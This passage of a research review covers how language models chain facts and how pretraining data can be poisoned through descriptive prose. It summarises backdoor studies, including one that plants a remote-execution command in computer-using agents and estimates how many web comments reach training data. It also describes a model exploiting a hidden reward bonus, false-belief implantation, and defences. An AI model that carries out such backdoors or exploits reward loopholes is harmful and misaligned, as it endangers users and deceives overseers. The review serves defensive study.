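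For the two best scores, the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. These add no information but give the model more tokens over which to compute. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. Its figures are also less certain, because Google doesn't let users switch off the model's reasoning, and the workaround may have let some hidden reasoning through. Newer models aren't always better, as Claude Opus 4 beat its successor, Opus 4.5. Still, the gain since GPT-4 is large. Gemini 3 Pro can usually name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (lead), without writing out intermediate steps.

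### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Models can evidently chain facts in a single step, but it is unclear why this is harder with newly learned facts. Balesni and colleagues suggested that the problem is the "bridge", the item that links the two facts. A model that learns "Russ's spouse is Hay" learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it needs Hay as the input to another lookup, and the output and input representations may not match. Three papers from 2026 have examined parts of this explanation.

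Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts and on two-hop questions built from some of them. The model learned to answer new two-hop questions, but only if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. In the end, it didn't matter whether the first fact was new to two-hop questions.

The model had identified the bridge by layer 5, so the upper layers had to look up the second fact. But for a fact that had appeared only on its own in training, the lower layers had always done the lookup, and the upper layers had only turned the answer into a word. When Zhang and colleagues made the upper and lower halves share parameters and ran the model twice, the same parameters handled both steps, and the model succeeded on every kind of question.

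If that is right, how well a model uses facts depends on the form in which they appeared in its training data. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) varied this form directly in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They pretrained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts but almost none that combined two, such as when someone's friend was born.

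Karmim and colleagues then added texts that combined two facts for some of the people. Texts that named the friend left two-hop accuracy at 2%. Texts that gave the friend's birthday without naming the friend raised it to 54%, and a mixture of formats raised it to 76%. For people who did not appear in these texts, accuracy never rose above 2%.

Much of the improvement may not come from reasoning, since a sentence that gives the birthday of someone's friend already joins the two facts. Karmim and colleagues themselves conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general skill. They found no benefit from size between 124 million and 774 million parameters, and argue that adding parameters cannot make up for missing exposure. That claim extrapolates far beyond the very small models they tested, and Gemini 3 Pro's results on deliberately odd combinations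 count against it, at least for facts that occur in many contexts.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) tested the easier task of combining a new fact with one the model already knew. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters learned, for example, that a person had become a citizen of Japan. They could nearly always state the new fact, but correctly answered only 30% of questions such as who leads that person's country. Many of their mistakes were to give the intermediate answer, such as "Japan". Adding machine-written practice questions for each fact left accuracy at 27% to 34%.

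Shi traced the failure to the activations at the phrase "the country she is a citizen of". After fine-tuning, these activations still resembled the representation of the old country more often than that of the new one. In one of the models, replacing them with that model's own representation of the new country roughly doubled accuracy, so the second step worked more often when it had the right input.

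Shi then built this correction into training by adding a loss term. It penalises the squared distance between the model's activations at *d*, a phrase that refers to the bridge, and the original model's activations when it reads the new item *o* in a neutral sentence. Accuracy rose to 62–71%, above the 51–54% that the models achieved on the same chains with their original knowledge.

Together, the studies by Zhang and Shi suggest two separate obstacles to chaining facts. Fine-tuning stores a new first fact in a form that the next step can't use, and it stores a new second fact where the next step can't access it. A model that has to chain two new facts would face both obstacles, which may be why Balesni and colleagues saw complete failure in that case and partial success with one new fact. Neither obstacle clearly depends on model size.

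### Two complications for forecasts

The chatbot scores rose with model size, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 at inferring unstated facts, but such trends depend on what researchers measure. Meinke and Evans had models write short profiles of teachers. In the training examples, about 80% of teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. They added separate statements that teachers in a country missing from the examples, such as Italy, broke the pattern. They measured how far these statements shifted the log-odds of a woman or a man in the stated direction.

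From the smallest GPT-3 model to the largest, the shifts were 0.31, 0.18, 0.36 and 0.52. The largest shift multiplies the odds by about 1.7 and the smallest by 1.2, a modest difference given that the largest model is several hundred times the size of the smallest. Llama-2 7B shifted by 1.46, more than Llama-2 13B (0.99) and far more than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Differences between model families, or in how the researchers fine-tuned them, evidently mattered more than size. The effect also appeared when the prompt named a country's capital instead of the country, although it was weaker and again largest in the biggest GPT-3 model, at 0.31.

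Results also depend on when in training a model is tested. The instability that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo 3 on the city and function tasks also appeared in simpler tests. In one, the worked examples in a prompt happen to have the answers 1, 2 and 3, and the model must solve the next sum instead of continuing the count. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Because this test measures in-context learning, it shows how sudden the swings can be but not how large they are for out-of-context reasoning.

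The swings don't appear to be momentary noise, because a single further training step barely changed the model's answers, and averaging the parameters of five saved copies reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues suspect that general methods compete with shallow shortcuts for a limited number of parameters, and that which of them wins depends on the most recent training data. Larger models generalised more often, while small ones sometimes kept using the shortcut throughout pretraining, but the larger models showed the same instability on harder tasks. Researchers who compare models using one saved copy of each can therefore mistake an effect of when pretraining stopped for an effect of size.

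## Poisoning a model through descriptive text

Anyone can publish text on the web, and developers collect much of the web for pretraining. An attacker can therefore attempt data poisoning, which means placing text in a model's training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. A model that acts on descriptions can learn this behaviour from ordinary prose about what a model does in some situation. Developers who search their data for examples of the bad behaviour could find demonstrations of it, but they would miss these descriptions.

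### A description that revealed a hidden reward

Berglund and colleagues built a toy version of this problem in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on their chatbot descriptions, then trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever outputs earn a high reward. The prompt asked in English for a film review by Pangolin. The reward for a reply *y* was

R(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 · german(*y*),

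where sentiment(*y*) runs from 0 to 1 and german(*y*) is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise.

Control models, whose fine-tuning data lacked the descriptions of Pangolin, learned to write more positive reviews but levelled off at a reward of about 0.95 and never found the bonus for replying in German. After 500 training steps, models trained on the descriptions replied in German 88% of the time and had an average reward of 9.16.

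Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does at least occasionally. The descriptions probably made German replies just common enough for the reward to reinforce them. After that, the models tended to answer in German even when the prompt named other chatbots, so the description helped them find the loophole but wasn't needed for them to keep using it.

This experiment made the planted behaviour easier to produce, because the later training rewarded it. A real attacker would have to expect later training that doesn't reward the behaviour and may discourage it.

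### Descriptions against demonstrations

Early work on poisoning pretraining data used demonstrations. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of up to 7 billion parameters on data that included invented chats showing the bad behaviour. These chats made up 0.1% of the data. One backdoor made models produce gibberish, and it still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts after clean fine-tuning. Another, meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not last.

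Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared demonstrations of a planted behaviour with descriptions of it. Their models operated a computer by issuing commands, and the planted behaviour was a fixed command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. They trained Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Each model then went through post-training with no poisoned data: fine-tuning on good examples, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

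They tested two triggers, a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page, and a kind of ordinary text that a user's own request might contain. For each of about 1,000 prompts, they sampled 32 replies and counted the attack as successful if any of them contained the command. The table gives this success rate and the share of individual replies that contained the command, averaged over three training runs.

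| Trigger and model size | Descriptions, 32 tries | Descriptions, single try | Demonstrations, 32 tries | Demonstrations, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, 0.6B | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text, 1.7B | 51.9% | 10.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text, 4B | 92.7% | 50.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 4.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
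| Rare string, 4B | 10.5% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-try figure better measures the risk in any one request, and it can't be calculated from the 32-try figure. If every try had the same independent chance *p* of success, the 32-try rate would be 1 − (1 − *p*)³², and a rate of 10.5% would imply that *p* is about 0.35%. The measured single-try rate is 1.8%, roughly five times higher, so the successes must cluster in certain prompts. About nine in ten prompts never produced the command, and the rest produced it on roughly one try in six.

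The poison clearly caused the behaviour. Models trained on clean data never issued the command, and after post-training the poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of replies to prompts without the trigger. The poisoned models also did as well as clean models on ordinary benchmarks, so a test of general ability would not reveal the poisoning. Instances of the ordinary trigger that appeared in no poisoned document worked as well as those that did appear.

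Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, and its first stage, fine-tuning on examples, made the backdoor much more visible. With descriptions and the ordinary trigger, the 4B models' success rate averaged 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after that first stage and 92.7% at the end of post-training. Hu and colleagues attribute the low initial rate to the test's chat format, which a freshly pretrained model has not yet learned.

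The average success rate of poisoning through descriptions rose with model size under both triggers, as accuracy had in the chatbot experiments. Hu and colleagues expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but the individual runs are weaker evidence of a trend than the averages. Success rates in the three 1.7B runs with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. In single runs with 50,000 poisoned documents and the rare trigger, the rates from the smallest model to the largest were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, although these models also had different amounts of clean data.

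### Belief or association

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which later training on clean chats overwrites. They think descriptions instead teach a belief about how to respond in a given situation, and nothing in the clean training contradicts that belief.

The results fit this explanation but don't establish it, because the planted command was a fixed string that appeared in the documents. A model could produce the command just by recalling that it goes with the trigger, as the smallest GPT-3 may have done with Quokka's fixed phrase.

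The demonstrations contained the same trigger and command as the descriptions, so recall can explain why they did so much worse only if it depends on format, which it may. The demonstrations were laid out as chats, in formats that differed from the one the finished agent used, whereas the descriptions took many forms of prose. Without holding a belief in either case, a model might have tied the command to the chat layouts when trained on demonstrations and to the trigger alone when trained on descriptions.

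It would be better evidence of belief if the model acted appropriately in situations that no document mentions, or correctly answered indirect questions about the rule. Hu and colleagues measured only the fixed command, so they leave open whether behaviour that adapts to the situation would be as persistent.

Enough descriptions can produce something closer to belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, with 40,000 documents each. One was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then tested whether the model used the fact in related work, such as writing code for a smart oven, and whether it kept to the fact under pressure.

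Models trained on a false fact usually held to it, even when told that they had been trained on something false or when another model argued against it for four turns. They held less firmly to false facts that contradict basic knowledge. For example, a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

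Tests of the model's activations also gave mixed results. A simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones labelled most of the implanted facts as true. A stricter classifier, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues point out that detecting an implanted fact this way doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because training on synthetic text might leave other traces.

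Their experiments also show why reciting a fact is weak evidence that a model believes it. Making the training documents more varied without changing their number barely affected answers to direct questions, but it made the models much better at using the fact's consequences. Producing a planted command on cue is closer to answering a direct question, so it is also weak evidence of belief.

Putting a false fact in the prompt has a shallower effect. *Believe It or Not* found that models often abandoned false facts from the prompt when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that models fine-tuned to adopt whatever facts the prompt states have the same weakness to a lesser degree.

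### Whether labels protect

Web text contains many false statements, and models might learn to discount those from unreliable sources. Berglund and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-3-175B on descriptions of 60 chatbots from two invented news sources that always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included text with no named source that supported one of the two descriptions. The model was then asked what the other 20 did. It repeated the more reliable source's description in 98% of cases when that source had always been right, and in 92% when it had been right three times in four. This test measured only recall of the description. Early attempts to make the model act on the more reliable description were inconclusive.

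Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a similar effect when the only cue to a definition's reliability was a random string. They marked each definition of an alias with one of two such strings. In the first round of training, definitions with one string always agreed with the questions and answers in the data, and definitions with the other never did. In the second round, the model saw only new definitions, and it learned more from those with the reliable string. The effect was small, and it disappeared under some word orders. In one test, the model learned even more from definitions marked with a string it had never seen before, which the researchers couldn't explain.

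In both experiments, other training text showed which source to trust. A warning alone works much less well. In May 2026, researchers reported this effect, which they called negation neglect. They wrote documents that presented six false claims as true, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Before and after the text, they added emphatic warnings that it was false. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-397B on these documents raised its rate of belief in the claims from 2.5% to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% without the warnings. When the same documents were in the prompt, the rate was only 15.3%.

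Warnings around every sentence that mentioned the claim didn't help, and labels calling it fiction or giving it a 3% chance of being true didn't either. Naming the real winner helped somewhat, lowering the rate to 39.9%.

Putting the denial inside the claim worked far better. With sentences such as "Ed Sheeran did not win", belief fell to 0% for one claim and 7% for another. A likely reason is that a model trained to predict the next word can learn to predict a warning and "Ed Sheeran won" separately, without having to connect them. When "not" is part of the sentence, the model has to learn the denial to predict the sentence.

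The remaining 7% came from an invented man whom the documents described as not a dentist. When asked open questions, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it still filled in "dentist" when completing a sentence about him. When the researchers stopped training it to predict words about dentistry, the rate fell to 1.6%. Evidently, a model can learn to deny a claim about someone and still associate him with it.

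The researchers also showed that a model can learn to predict the documents while treating the claim as false. They trained it on the documents together with answers that denied the claim, and it predicted the documents as well as a model trained without those answers. But when they continued training on the documents alone, the model quickly went back to treating the claim as true. Ordinary training seems to favour this outcome, and it isn't clear why.

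Some cues may work better than a warning alone. In informal experiments, the LessWrong user gabeorosan found that attributing a text to a known fiction author, or quoting an expert who disputed it, significantly lowered the model's belief in it. But *Believe It or Not* found that replacing the people and institutions in its documents with more or less credible ones made no difference. Labelling suspect text is therefore a poor substitute for removing it. This may also be true of examples of bad behaviour. Qwen3-30B became misaligned after training on harmful chats marked as examples to avoid, although not every model did.

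### How much text an attacker needs

The lowest estimate comes from a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They put a backdoor in 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters that makes them produce gibberish. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13B model, the poison was 0.00016% of the training tokens. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably at any size.

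This number doesn't carry over to more complicated behaviour. The study tested its models before any post-training and warns that the pattern may not hold for more harmful behaviour. When Hu and colleagues used 250 documents, the command didn't appear after post-training in any of five runs. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, a 4B model issued it on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries, but that was a single run, and the rate was higher than in a run with 50,000 documents. Their headline result of 92.7% required roughly half a million documents.

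An attacker must also get the text into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment planted on a web page would end up there. They found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these three rates gives a chance of about 0.13%.

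At that rate, placing 250 documents would take nearly 200,000 attempts, and placing half a million documents would take almost 400 million. The real numbers could be lower, because most failed attempts come from pages without comments, which an attacker could skip, or higher, because many sites block automated posting. Graf and colleagues tested only one open data pipeline and did not post anything on live sites.

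They also found that such text, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, made models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters favour one company over a rival about 19 percentage points more often. Fine-tuning on clean data removed most of this effect, and more of it in larger models, leaving 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. Text without chat labels, which is harder to filter out, had no lasting effect on the largest model.

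This is the opposite of the size trend that Hu and colleagues found, but the two studies planted different behaviours. Graf and colleagues used sample questions and answers to plant a general preference, without a trigger. Ordinary fine-tuning may well disturb a general preference, but it is unlikely to change a response to a trigger that never appears in the fine-tuning data. The model sizes in the two studies also barely overlap. Neither trend can safely be extended to the largest models.

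### Filtering the data and checking the actions

Developers can favour trusted sources, give less weight to anonymous web text, or remove comments before training. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing copies of a page over time and treating newly added comments as suspect. They tested none of these measures, and each would discard some useful text.

Descriptions are harder to filter out because they look like ordinary documents, so a search for chat transcripts would miss them. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, every poisoned document contained the same command. A search for commands that recur across otherwise unrelated documents might have found them, but the experiments didn't test any filter. Even a good filter would fail against an attack built from individually harmless facts.

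A developer can also question the finished model. Slocum and colleagues found that asking a model whether it held any surprising beliefs often exposed the implanted fact. This worked partly because the synthetic documents used many words expressing surprise, which a poisoner's documents might not. Fine-tuning on a single topic also made models bring up that topic unprompted, but mixing in ordinary text reduced this. Poison in pretraining data is mixed with far more ordinary text, so questioning may be less likely to expose it.

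Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions more practical. Whatever the trigger, the agent must eventually issue the harmful command, and software can inspect that command before it runs. Developers can also confine the agent to an isolated environment, limit its permissions, or require a person to approve risky operations. These checks don't depend on finding the poison, but Hu and colleagues did not test them against their backdoor. The checks would do little to stop an agent from writing subtly flawed code, and nothing to stop a model from recommending one company's products over another's.
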